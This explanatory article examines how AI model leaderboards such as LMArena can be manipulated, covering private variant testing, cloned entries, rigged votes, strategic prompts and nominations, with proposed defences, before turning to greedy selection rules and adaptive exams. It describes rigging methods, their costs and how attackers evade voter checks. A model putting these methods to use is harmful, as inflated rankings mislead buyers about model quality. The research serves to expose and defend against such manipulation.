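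A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude as LMArena's estimate. On the arena's scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If 50 identical copies each receive 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of each score is about 6 points, and the best copy should score about 14 points too high.

The 11 points that LMArena calls "minimal" would move a model three or four places. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top model on Arena, as the site is now called, won only 58% of its votes against the 20th. That corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or about 3 per place. A move of three or four places can decide which models a buyer considers if they shortlist only the top five.

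### Luck and fit with the arena

The two sides were partly measuring different things. LMArena simulated identical copies of a model, whose scores can differ only by luck. According to The Decoder, the researchers who wrote the paper consider that assumption unrealistic, because versions of a model often differ in capability.

Both sources of variation can go into one formula. Let variant $i$ score

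$$q + a_i + \sigma\varepsilon_i,$$

where $a_i$ is how much more the arena's voters like this variant than the average one in its family. Suppose $a_i$ has a standard deviation of 8 points across variants and the random error has one of 6. Together they give the scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8^2 + 6^2} = 10$, so the best of 27 variants will score about 20 points above the family's average. If the arena then discards the old votes and collects fresh ones, the winner gets a new random error that is zero on average. The share of its lead that survives is

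$$\frac{8^2}{8^2 + 6^2} = 64\%,$$

or about 13 points. The other 7 were luck.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the arena, makes the same distinction and argues that the lasting part is no problem, since a benchmark is meant to help people find the best model. This holds if voters prefer the variant because its answers are more accurate. But if they prefer longer or more flattering answers, the developer has raised the score without raising quality, and more votes from the same kind of voter will not correct it.

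Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came close to this second case. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version as a separate entry and released more than 2,000 battle results for inspection. The public needed votes on the version it could download, because fresh votes on the customised version would only have confirmed that version's high score.

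Entering more versions can also help a developer learn what the voters like. When the Cohere team went from one variant to three, its share of the arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from the arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena. The model's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

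LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters to pick winners, so the result can't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. The experiment still makes it plausible that a developer can fit a model to the arena's prompts without improving it elsewhere.

### What the operators changed

LMArena first planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and keep the mark until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It adopted a broader but less precise rule. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 any model that was tested anonymously and then released carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough fresh votes".

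If the private votes still count after release, new votes only dilute the gain from luck. LMArena's 11-point gain after 3,000 votes would fall to roughly 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes, and to under 3 after 9,000 more than the original 3,000. Discarding the private votes at release would remove the gain at once. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

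Another rule deals with models like Maverick. A provider that wants a score listed before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the entry if the two differ. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's April 2026 policy, already included this requirement.

The central demand of *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many private variants each provider may test at once, for example to three. Arena did not accept this. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test several private variants and withdraw them, but they can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

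Private testing has legitimate uses, such as asking users which of two finished versions they prefer. Publishing every score would at least let readers see that a winner was the best of 27, but it would not remove the advantage of submitting many versions, because a buyer who looks only at the top of the list would still see the version with the luckiest score.

### When every entry is public

Hays and colleagues study that situation. They assume that there is no private testing and that every submitted model appears on the leaderboard. Each producer has some distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter. Voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and each pair of models receives $s$ votes. A producer wants the top model overall or in some category, such as models with openly available weights or models below a certain price.

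Entering a clone has two effects. First, the clone draws its own votes, which gives the producer an extra chance of a lucky score. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, and it always helps the producer. Second, the clone's battles change the estimated strengths of all the other models. This can help or hurt the producer, but the effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

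The simplest example has $n$ producers with one model each, all of equal quality. Each wins with probability $1/n$. If one of them enters $k$ copies, its chance of winning becomes

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}.$$

With nine rivals and five copies, the producer's chance of winning is 5/14, or about 36%, up from 1/10 with a single submission. Each copy has only a 1/14 chance, but the producer needs just one to win. The buyer loses nothing in this example because all the models are equally good, but does lose when a lucky copy of a slightly worse model is chosen over a better one.

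By the general theorem, submitting one more copy of a model raises the producer's expected payoff if the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning and the numbers of models and of votes per pair are large enough. More precisely, for fixed positive numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there must be a set of leaderboards that together carry at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the producer's total interest. On each of them, the model must have a probability of at least $\delta$ of winning, and the probability that all of the producer's models lose must also be at least $\delta$. The first probability condition excludes models with no real chance of winning, which gain nothing from cloning, and the second excludes producers that are certain to win, which don't need clones.

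The theorem requires many votes, even though the advantage comes from having too few, because many votes make the new-competitor effect small compared with the extra chance. But if the models differ in quality, more votes also make the winner more predictable, and fewer models then meet the conditions. The theorem gives no minimum number of votes or models, so it can't show on its own whether cloning helps on a given leaderboard.

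Hays and colleagues ran simulations based on Arena's data from 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true qualities, added between one and five clones of each model, and simulated new votes, giving each pair of models the average number of votes per pair in that arena. They recorded the rank of the highest-ranked copy.

Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. The largest gains, around eight places on average, came on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, where pairs had more votes. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained the most, because a small rise in score moved them past many others, while the very best and worst models gained almost nothing.

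These gains are simulated, so they don't show that anyone has cloned a public model to climb the ranking. Clones would also be hard to define. Arena's changelog lists Claude Opus 5 separately at its "high" and "max" settings, which buyers may want to compare. Banning every close relative would remove this kind of useful information, but developers could get around a ban on exact copies by making tiny changes.

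### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule that avoids having to identify clones. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, each producer must rank its own models without knowing how the votes will turn out. The operator then works as follows:

1. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes in the usual way.
2. It takes each producer's models in the order the producer gave, and lowers any model's score that exceeds the score of a model ranked above it. Each model thus ends up with the lowest fitted score among itself and the models its producer placed higher.
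3. It ranks all the models by these corrected scores.

Suppose a producer enters two clones, A and B, each with a true score of 1500, and ranks A first. One clone scores 1510 and the other 1490. Since the clones are identical, either is equally likely to get the higher score.

| | Fitted scores | Best under the usual rule | Corrected scores | Best after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is lucky | A 1510, B 1490 | 1510 | A 1510, B 1490 | 1510 |
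| B is lucky | A 1490, B 1510 | 1510 | A 1490, B 1490 | 1490 |
| Average | | 1510 | | 1500 |

Under the usual rule, the producer can always use the lucky score. After the correction, its best score is always A's, which averages 1500, the same as for a single entry. Adding more clones below A doesn't change this, because none of them can finish above it.

Taking the lower score is essential. Hays and colleagues mention a similar method for academic peer review, in which authors rank their own papers and the organisers effectively average the scores that conflict with the ranking. Here, averaging would leave A's lucky 1510 in place and give both clones 1500 in the other case. The producer's expected score would be 1505, which keeps half the advantage.

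The guarantee is approximate. With enough models and votes per pair, a producer who does anything other than enter each distinct model once can gain at most a little, whatever rankings the producers submit. Some gain can remain because of the new-competitor effect. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning was close to zero, though a few models rose by up to about two places.

If producers rank their models correctly, the correction also can't increase the largest error in the scores. Suppose every fitted score is within 10 points of the true score. Each model has the lowest true score in the group made up of itself and the models ranked above it, so the lowest fitted score in that group is also within 10 points of that model's true score.

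But producers may have a reason to rank their models incorrectly. Hays and colleagues give the example of a producer with a closed model, a, that is slightly better than its open-weight model, b. Neither can win overall, but b might win among open-weight models. Suppose a happens to score 1390 and b 1410. If the producer honestly ranked a first, b's score drops to 1390 and b may lose the open-weight category. Ranking b first protects b's score, and a lower score for a doesn't matter because a couldn't win anything.

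This temptation is small when there are enough votes, because a truly better model will then rarely score below a worse one. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is also least necessary then. Honest mistakes can distort scores too. If a producer mistakenly places a model worth 1500 below one worth 1400, the better model's score stays at about 1400 however many people vote.

Two variants deal with these problems. One, the uncertainty-aware version, applies the correction only between models whose confidence intervals overlap, so clear evidence from voters overrides the producer's ranking. With unlimited votes, it ranks the models correctly whatever the producers submit. Its protection against clones is slightly weaker, by the probability that the confidence intervals are wrong.

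The other variant corrects scores separately within each leaderboard. In the example, a closed model would no longer affect scores on the open-weight list, so the producer could rank a first without hurting b. Hays and colleagues prove that honest ranking is then best with any number of votes, if the producer enters only one copy of each model. However, the operator has to define every leaderboard in advance, and two models may appear in opposite orders on different lists.

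In the simulations, You-Rank-We-Rank stayed more accurate than the usual method at most levels of error in the producers' rankings. It lost its advantage only when correcting the rankings took about as many swaps of neighbouring models as there were models.

The biggest weakness for a live leaderboard is that the proofs assume all the models arrive together. If a developer can add models later, it can enter a clone, wait for the score and, if the score is disappointing, enter another clone ranked above the first. The new clone is at the top of the developer's list, so no earlier score limits it. Repeating this until a clone scores well by luck restores the best-of-$N$ advantage that the rule was meant to remove.

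### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015) had already addressed repeated submissions to machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder*. Competitors predict the labels of hidden examples, see their score on a public leaderboard and try again. These scores leak information about the hidden labels, even when they are precise and honestly reported.

A competitor can exploit this without building a useful model. Suppose each label is yes or no. The competitor submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, so the combination scores higher still. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden examples, the combination's expected lead over 50% grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, but it does no better than guessing on new examples.

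The Ladder lets competitors learn little about the hidden labels from their displayed scores. The operator sets a minimum step, $\eta$, and changes a competitor's displayed score only when a new submission beats the previous best by more than that step, rounding the new score to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. If the step is 1 percentage point and the board shows 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% changes nothing, while one that scores 81.4% moves the board to 81%. With this step, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the competitor makes.

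Blum and Hardt prove that the gap between the displayed score and the true performance of the best submission so far is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The guarantee holds even if the competitor designs each submission after seeing all earlier feedback. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so thousands of attempts weaken the guarantee very little.

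The theorem assumes a fixed set of hidden examples with correct answers, so it doesn't apply directly to an arena, where the voters and opponents keep changing. The minimum step could still make cloning less attractive. Suppose an arena showed a new version's score only if it beat the developer's previous best by 20 points, and the standard error was 6. If the first copy scored its true value, 26 more copies would have about a 1% chance of raising the displayed score. The operator would have to link all of a developer's entries, since a new account would have no previous best to beat.

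The same step would also hide real improvements of less than 20 points. Twenty points cover about seven places at the spacing that Hays and colleagues report near the top of Arena.

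## Influencing votes, prompts and rival entries in model arenas

A developer who enters 27 versions of a model in an arena still needs votes for at least one of them. Someone can also raise a model's ranking by influencing votes between two other models, by influencing the prompts that voters type, or by entering models they don't expect to win.

### Why a vote between two models can move a third

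When the operators of an arena fit the Bradley-Terry model, every model's expected number of wins comes out equal to its actual number:

$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of battles that model $i$ has won, $n_{ij}$ is the number of battles between $i$ and $j$, and the $\gamma$s are the fitted strengths. Each model's strength appears in the equations of all its opponents. If a new vote between B and C changes their strengths, A's strength generally has to change too for A's equation to hold.

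Suppose each pair among three models meets 100 times, and ten voters who prefer B to C vote for C instead.

| | Honest votes | After ten B–C votes change |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45–55 | 45–55 |
| A against C | 70–30 | 70–30 |
| B against C | 65–35 | 55–45 |
| Total wins of A, B, C | 115, 120, 65 | 115, 110, 75 |
| Leader | B, by 12 points | A, by 12 points |

A takes first place although nobody changed a vote about A, and B still beats A by 55 to 45 when the two meet.

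In social choice theory, a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the order of A and B depends only on how voters compare those two. Bradley-Terry rankings and the Borda count both fail this condition. Hays and colleagues restate a theorem from Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) that the two rules give the same order when every pair of models meets equally often. Then $n_{ij}$ is the same for every pair, so the right-hand side of the equation is larger for a stronger model. Ranking by strength is therefore the same as ranking by total wins, which is a Borda count with one point per win.

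Live arenas pair some models more often than others, and Hays and colleagues warn that the equivalence with the Borda count may then fail. The Borda count's known weaknesses are therefore only good guesses about what might manipulate an arena's rankings, and each needs testing on real votes.

### How few votes can change the leader

Some votes affect the scores more than others. If the fitted model gives a competitor a 95% chance of winning and it loses, the loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss in an even match (0.95 against 0.5). *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that deleting two votes, or 0.003% of a Chatbot Arena dataset, changed the top model from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview. In both deleted votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model.

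Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched 57,477 arena votes on 64 models for the changes with the largest effect. Reversing three votes was enough to change the leader. Outsiders normally can't alter stored votes, but adding nine well-chosen votes also changed the leader, even when each vote went to the higher-scoring model in the pair. Honest voters could easily have cast those nine votes, so the result mostly shows how close the top two models were.

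The researchers also applied a stricter test that required the challenger's whole confidence interval to lie above its rival's. Passing it took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the arena data, the number of reversed votes needed rose from 1 to 12. Declaring ties between models with overlapping intervals would therefore block the manipulations that need the fewest changes, but a buyer with room for only $k$ models would still have to break the ties.

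### Rigged votes

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. They treated 90% of the votes as the existing record and used the rest to simulate other people voting during the attack. One attacker rigged only the battles that included the target model, which are about 1% of all battles on an arena with over 190 models. The other rigged every vote it could, including votes in battles without the target model.

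With 20,000 new votes, equal to about 1.3% of those already recorded, the first attacker raised its target about 4 places on average and the second about 10. Min and colleagues also report that a few hundred rigged votes can improve a model's rank, but the largest gains took far more. Phi-3-small-8k-Instruct, for instance, rose 15 places after about 27,000 votes.

In another test, the target never appeared in a new battle. The first attacker gained nothing, but the second still lifted the target from 92nd place to 87th or 86th, depending on how it chose its votes. The effect in the three-model table therefore also occurs in a large arena with uneven pairings.

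Because the answers are anonymous, an attacker may not know which models it is judging. The second attacker gained 8 places when Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in a tenth of the battles, but only 4 to 6 when they hid them in half. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced its gain by about one place at most.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, ran a similar test on a smaller public set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models, with at most 10,000 rigged votes. They added the rigged votes offline, not to the live leaderboard. The largest rise was 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. Rises of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. A simpler way of choosing votes raised models by at most 15 places but brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the more elaborate method. Both results assume that the attacker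 knows which models it is voting on.

### What rigging costs and what voter checks catch

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Chatbot Arena's developers to estimate how many votes and prompts an attack would require. Their simulated attacker votes only when it detects the target model, which it does with 95% accuracy. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. The target appeared so rarely that the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them. Raising the model in 129th place by four places took 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

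The number of prompts matters because the operator can limit them or make them expensive. Huang and colleagues write the total cost as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions and $m$ is the number that each account may take. The three costs are the price of an account, the price of an action and the one-time expense of preparing the attack. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so only the preparation remains, which the researchers put at $440.

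That figure doesn't account for the bot protection and rate limits Chatbot Arena already had. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, moving from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts, and tying each login to a phone number makes accounts harder to get. Huang and colleagues also estimate that refusing repeated prompts would raise the price of each action to about $2.20. At that price, 206,000 prompts would cost about $450,000.

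A developer promoting its own model could pay much less, because it can recognise that model's answers more easily than an outsider can. A rich attacker could also hire real people to vote. When Huang and colleagues published the estimates, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

Operators can also look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. Min and colleagues tested this on an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. Suspending accounts that repeated the same choice for 100 battles removed about 80% of the gain. But an attacker who voted normally about a fifth of the time reduced a statistical test's detection rate to 20% and gave up less than 15% of the rise in rank.

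Another defence discards unlikely votes, regardless of which account cast them. Min and colleagues' strictest version threw out every win by a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning. The attacker who rigged every battle still gained 6 or 7 places. The filter would also delete honest votes for unlikely winners, which would make strong models look stronger than they are.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting on them. This would hinder an attacker who waits for one particular model to appear before voting, but not one who casts a rigged vote in every battle.

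### Choosing the prompts

A party can also change a ranking using only honest votes. Suppose A wins 45% of its battles against B on English prompts and 80% on Hungarian ones. After 100 English votes, B leads 55 to 45. If A's supporters add 20 Hungarian prompts and judge the answers fairly, A should win 16 of them and lead 61 to 59.

Fleisig and colleagues tested what they call strategic prompting by finding the language in which each model ranked best and adding up to 10,000 battles in that language. The largest rise was 15 places, for Reka-core-20240501 on Hungarian prompts (33rd to 18th) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Croatian ones (38th to 23rd). Some models moved after only 500 added prompts. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to know which models are answering.

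These gains are probably overestimates. The added battles were copies of existing ones, and a language qualified with as few as 20 battles. A model can do well in 20 battles by luck, and copying them hundreds of times makes that result seem more certain than it is. New votes would correct some of this error. In Fleisig and colleagues' regression, models gained more when their best language had fewer battles, which fits this explanation.

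The proposed defence is to sort prompts into groups and give each group a fixed weight, so that adding prompts to a group can't increase that group's influence. If English counts for 95% of the score and Hungarian for 5%, A's average win rate against B stays at 46.75%, however many Hungarian prompts A's supporters add.

The weights are hard to choose. Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting the groups equally, but then A would average 62.5% and beat B without any manipulation. Equal weights also give a language with 20 votes as much influence as English, so a handful of rigged votes in that language could do more damage than before.

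An attacker can also pick a category that the operator hasn't separated. When Fleisig and colleagues sorted prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of language, models still rose by up to 14 places. They propose, but haven't tested, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that would avoid fixed categories by giving diminishing returns for similar prompts and answers.

### Entering models to help another

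In the honest column of the three-model table, A wins 70 of its 100 battles against C, and B wins 65 of its 100. If each extra copy of C gets the same results as the original, it gives A five more wins than B. One copy brings A and B level on 185 wins, and a second puts A ahead by 255 to 250.

Entering copies that are meant to lose to A is strategic nomination. Unlike cloning one's own best model, it doesn't depend on a lucky score. You-Rank-We-Rank wouldn't prevent it, since a producer could truthfully rank A above all the copies.

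For each target model, Fleisig and colleagues searched for the model whose copies would most improve the target's rank, then added ten copies of it. One target rose from 19th place to 4th, but targets typically gained 1 to 7 places. Each copy in the simulation had the original's results, so lucky votes counted repeatedly, as they did with the copied prompts. The researchers also assumed that the operator would accept ten copies and that the attacker could supply them, which would be hard with a competitor's closed model.

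Removing models already on a leaderboard gives a more realistic idea of the effect. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one model family at a time and refitted the scores, the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Part of this shift came from having fewer votes, since removing the same number of battles at random also caused some movement. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found larger shifts when they removed the most influential model from their arena data, along with 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by 10 places. An operator who retires a popular model for ordinary reasons can therefore reorder the rest by accident.

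Fleisig and colleagues also combined the two methods, first inserting copies and then adding favourable prompts. One model rose 45 places on a list that had started with 55, but only nine models rose by more than ten places.

### Harmonic weighting

The simplest protection against inserted models is to refuse large batches of similar entries. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the scoring based on a harmonic variant of the Borda count, which gives $1/r$ points to the candidate in place $r$, so the lower places are worth little and differ little from each other.

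Elections in two Pacific states provide some evidence. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and researchers documented strategic voting and strategic nomination there. The same tactics seem to be far less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

To adapt the idea to an arena, the operator first ranks the models by how they do head to head. It then multiplies the wins of the model in place $r$ by

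$$(1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted wins. The setting $\beta$ runs from 0, which leaves the votes unchanged, to 1, which applies the full harmonic weights. At $\beta = 0.75$, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth as 0.325.

The next table shows how far strategic nomination could lift a model at each setting. The last column, calculated from the rank correlations in the paper, shows roughly how many of the 1,485 pairs of models change order without any manipulation.

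| $\beta$ | Mean best rise (places) | Largest rise (places) | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 2.63 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 40 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increases the mean rise, from 2.74 to 2.81. A setting of 0.5 lowers both figures and reorders about half as many pairs. With full weights, the average model could gain more than under the normal rule.

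These results come from one dataset, and the researchers chose the best setting using the same data they tested it on. They haven't tested the weights against rigged votes or hand-picked prompts. The weights also make it harder for a low-ranked model to rise in the ranking, because its wins over the leaders count for less than their wins over it.

### Larger arenas need more manipulation

A dataset of 100,000 votes is small compared with Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million. Fleisig and colleagues repeated the attacks on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. Rigging the same percentage of votes produced about the same rise each time, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the arena.

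If that continues to hold, the equivalent of 10,000 rigged votes on the text leaderboard would be about 500,000. Rising even two or three places could take close to 100,000 votes. These estimates go far beyond the dataset sizes tested, and the researchers built the larger datasets by resampling the same votes.

Arena's code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the test data, so a buyer choosing a model for either task may be relying on a ranking that takes far fewer votes to rig.

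## Rules in which each choice depends on earlier ones

All the rankings discussed so far sort the entries once. An institution that wants variety recalculates, after every choice, how much each remaining entry would add to those already chosen, because the second-best test question, panel member or contract to review may largely repeat the best one. One entry's claims can then change the scores of other entries.

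*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes both forms of the greedy rule as ways to shorten a benchmark for language models. The simple form scores each question by how much it reveals about the abilities of a sample of models, then takes the top $k$. This can fill the test with questions that all separate the same few models. At each step, the marginal form adds the question that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the models' abilities.

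### How close the greedy choice comes to the best one

Suppose each candidate covers some topics, and the institution wants $k$ candidates that together cover as many as possible. Let the best $k$ candidates cover $m$ topics. Whatever the greedy rule has chosen so far, adding all of those $k$ candidates would make up its whole shortfall from $m$, so at least one of them would make up $1/k$ of it. The rule takes the candidate with the largest gain, which does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the previous shortfall, and after $k$ steps the rule has covered at least

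$$\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] m$$

topics. That is 75% of the best possible coverage for two places, and never less than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, for any number of places.

The proof assumes the reported topics are accurate. If some reports are false, the guarantee still holds for coverage calculated from the reports, but true coverage can be far lower.

### A false entry that helps another

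In the next table, three honest candidates compete for two places. The owner of M then adds a fourth entry, F, claiming that it covers topics 3 to 7 when it covers none of them.

| Entry | Topics claimed | Gain at the first choice | Gain once the rule has taken F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1, 6, 7 | 3 | 1 |
| M | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | – |

Without F, the rule takes A and B, which together cover six topics, the most any pair can cover. With F, it takes F and then M. That pair's claimed coverage is all seven topics, but its true coverage is only two, even though M's claim did not change.

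If the institution had ranked entries by the number of topics claimed, F would still have come first, but A or B would have taken second place and M would have stayed out. Under the marginal-gain rule, F also lowers the scores of M's rivals. Unlike a clone, F doesn't need to resemble M or get a lucky score.

An auditor who checks only M will find nothing wrong. Removing F afterwards isn't enough unless the institution reruns the whole selection. If the institution keeps M and fills the empty place by marginal gain, it selects A and covers five topics instead of six.

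Small lies can also do more damage here than under fixed scores, where the loss from one party's lie is always smaller than the overstatement. Suppose the rule picks two of three candidates. X covers topics 1 to 6, Y covers 7 to 12, and Z covers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. With honest reports, the rule picks X and Y, which cover all 12 topics. If Z also falsely claims topics 9 and 10, the rule picks Z first, with seven topics. X would then add three topics and Y only two, so the rule picks X second. Z and X actually cover eight topics, so two false claims have reduced coverage by four.

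Citizens' assemblies choose members by lottery instead of a greedy rule, but they have a similar weakness. Organisers set quotas for features such as age, and an algorithm draws a panel of volunteers that meets them. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that under Leximin, a leading algorithm, volunteers can guarantee themselves a place by misreporting their features. This is probably because a volunteer becomes indispensable by claiming a combination of features that is needed to meet the quotas and that few others have. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) cites a proof that, even as the pool grows, dishonest volunteers can raise their chance of selection from almost 0 to almost 1.

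### Adaptive tests

The best-documented rule of this kind is used to choose exam questions. The questions are the candidates, the length of the test is the budget, and the examinee is the strategic party. A computerised adaptive test estimates the examinee's ability after every answer, then selects the question that would be most informative at that estimate. Wang, Fellouris and Chang (2015) note in *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* that the entrance test for business schools (GMAT) and the licensing exam for American nurses both work this way.

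A common model sets the probability of a correct answer at

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the examinee's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success changes around $b$. The information that the question gives about $\theta$ is

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P).$$

This is largest when $P$ is one half, so the best question is one whose difficulty matches the examinee's ability. With $a = 1$, such a question scores 0.25. A question two points too easy, which the examinee would get right 88% of the time, scores about 0.10.

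An adaptive test gets harder after correct answers and easier after wrong ones. Examinees can't pick their questions, but they can get easier ones by deliberately answering wrongly.

### Failing on purpose

Howard Wainer discussed a way to exploit adaptive tests that allow revision in 1993. An examinee can answer everything wrongly, receive only easy questions, and then go back and correct the answers.

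Suppose an examinee has an ability of 2, on a scale where the population's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and gets 30 questions of difficulty −2 by failing on purpose. With $a = 1$, the examinee has a 98% chance of getting each one right on review, and a 58% chance of getting all 30 right. The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability that makes the answers most probable. A perfect record has no finite estimate, because a higher ability always makes it more probable, so the testers must set a maximum score. If that maximum is 3.5, the examinee has a 58% chance of scoring 1.5 points above their true ability. But one wrong answer lowers the estimate to about 1.4, and two lower it to about 0.6.

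*Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2018) simulated the strategy with this maximum of 3.5, using 10,000 examinees and 30 questions each. The next table compares honest examinees who couldn't revise with examinees who failed on purpose and then revised. In the block versions, examinees could change answers only until they moved on to the next block.

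| Behaviour and revision allowed | Root mean square error | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no revision | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Deliberate failure, free revision | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Deliberate failure, two blocks | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Deliberate failure, three blocks | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Deliberate failure, six blocks | 0.23 | 0.00 |

With free revision, the average gain was small, but the errors were about four times as large as when examinees answered honestly. High-ability examinees tended to gain and low-ability examinees tended to lose. Guessing at random before revising, which produced an average inflation of 0.21, worked at least as well as failing on purpose and takes much less time.

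Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, had reached the opposite conclusion about who gains. In their analysis, able examinees always lost, and weaker ones gained at most 0.2 points. The difference probably comes from how each method scores a perfect record. Cui and colleagues gave every perfect record 3.5, however easy the questions were, while Gershon and Bergstrom's scoring accounted for difficulty. A Bayesian estimate also does this, by combining the answers with the spread of abilities in the population. In the example above, it would put a perfect record at about 1.2, well below the examinee's true ability of 2. Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999), in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, found both inflated and deflated scores in simulated and live tests, depending partly on whether they used maximum likelihood or Bayesian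 estimation.

Most adaptive tests banned revising answers, a restriction examinees dislike. The block method is a compromise that Stocking had studied at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind several American admission tests, in *Revising Answers to Items in Computerized Adaptive Tests* (1996). In Cui and colleagues' simulation, dividing the test into six blocks of five questions removed nearly all the distortion, though examinees still couldn't return to an earlier block.

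Even then, examinees can use a subtler trick. If the next question looks easier, their last answer was probably wrong, so they change it. This raised scores by only about 0.05 on average, partly because examinees who know an answer is wrong may still not know the right one.

Wang and colleagues tried to use scoring to make it safe for examinees to revise their answers freely. They designed a multiple-choice test that gives partial credit for corrected answers, and proved that its estimate of an examinee's ability approaches the true value as the number of questions grows, whatever the pattern of revisions. However, the proof assumes that first answers follow the usual statistical model, and an examinee who fails on purpose violates that assumption.

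### How Kaplan collected the GRE's questions

Predictable choices also make a test easier to prepare for. A purely greedy test starts every examinee at the same estimate, so everyone gets the same first question. There are at most two possible second questions and four possible third ones, so a list of seven questions would prepare anyone for the first three steps. Examinees of similar ability also tend to see the same questions later on.

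In November 1993, ETS introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools require. Examinees could take it on almost any day. According to the court opinion in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997), ETS used one pool of questions continuously until October 1994, although it had told New York legislators in May 1994 that it used many pools at once.

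The test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 employees to take the test in the second half of 1994 and asked them to remember what they saw. It compiled about 200 questions then in use, which Kaplan claimed was 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan had a commercial interest in the outcome. Judge Motz left open whether Kaplan had copied the questions partly to delay a type of test it had no course ready for.

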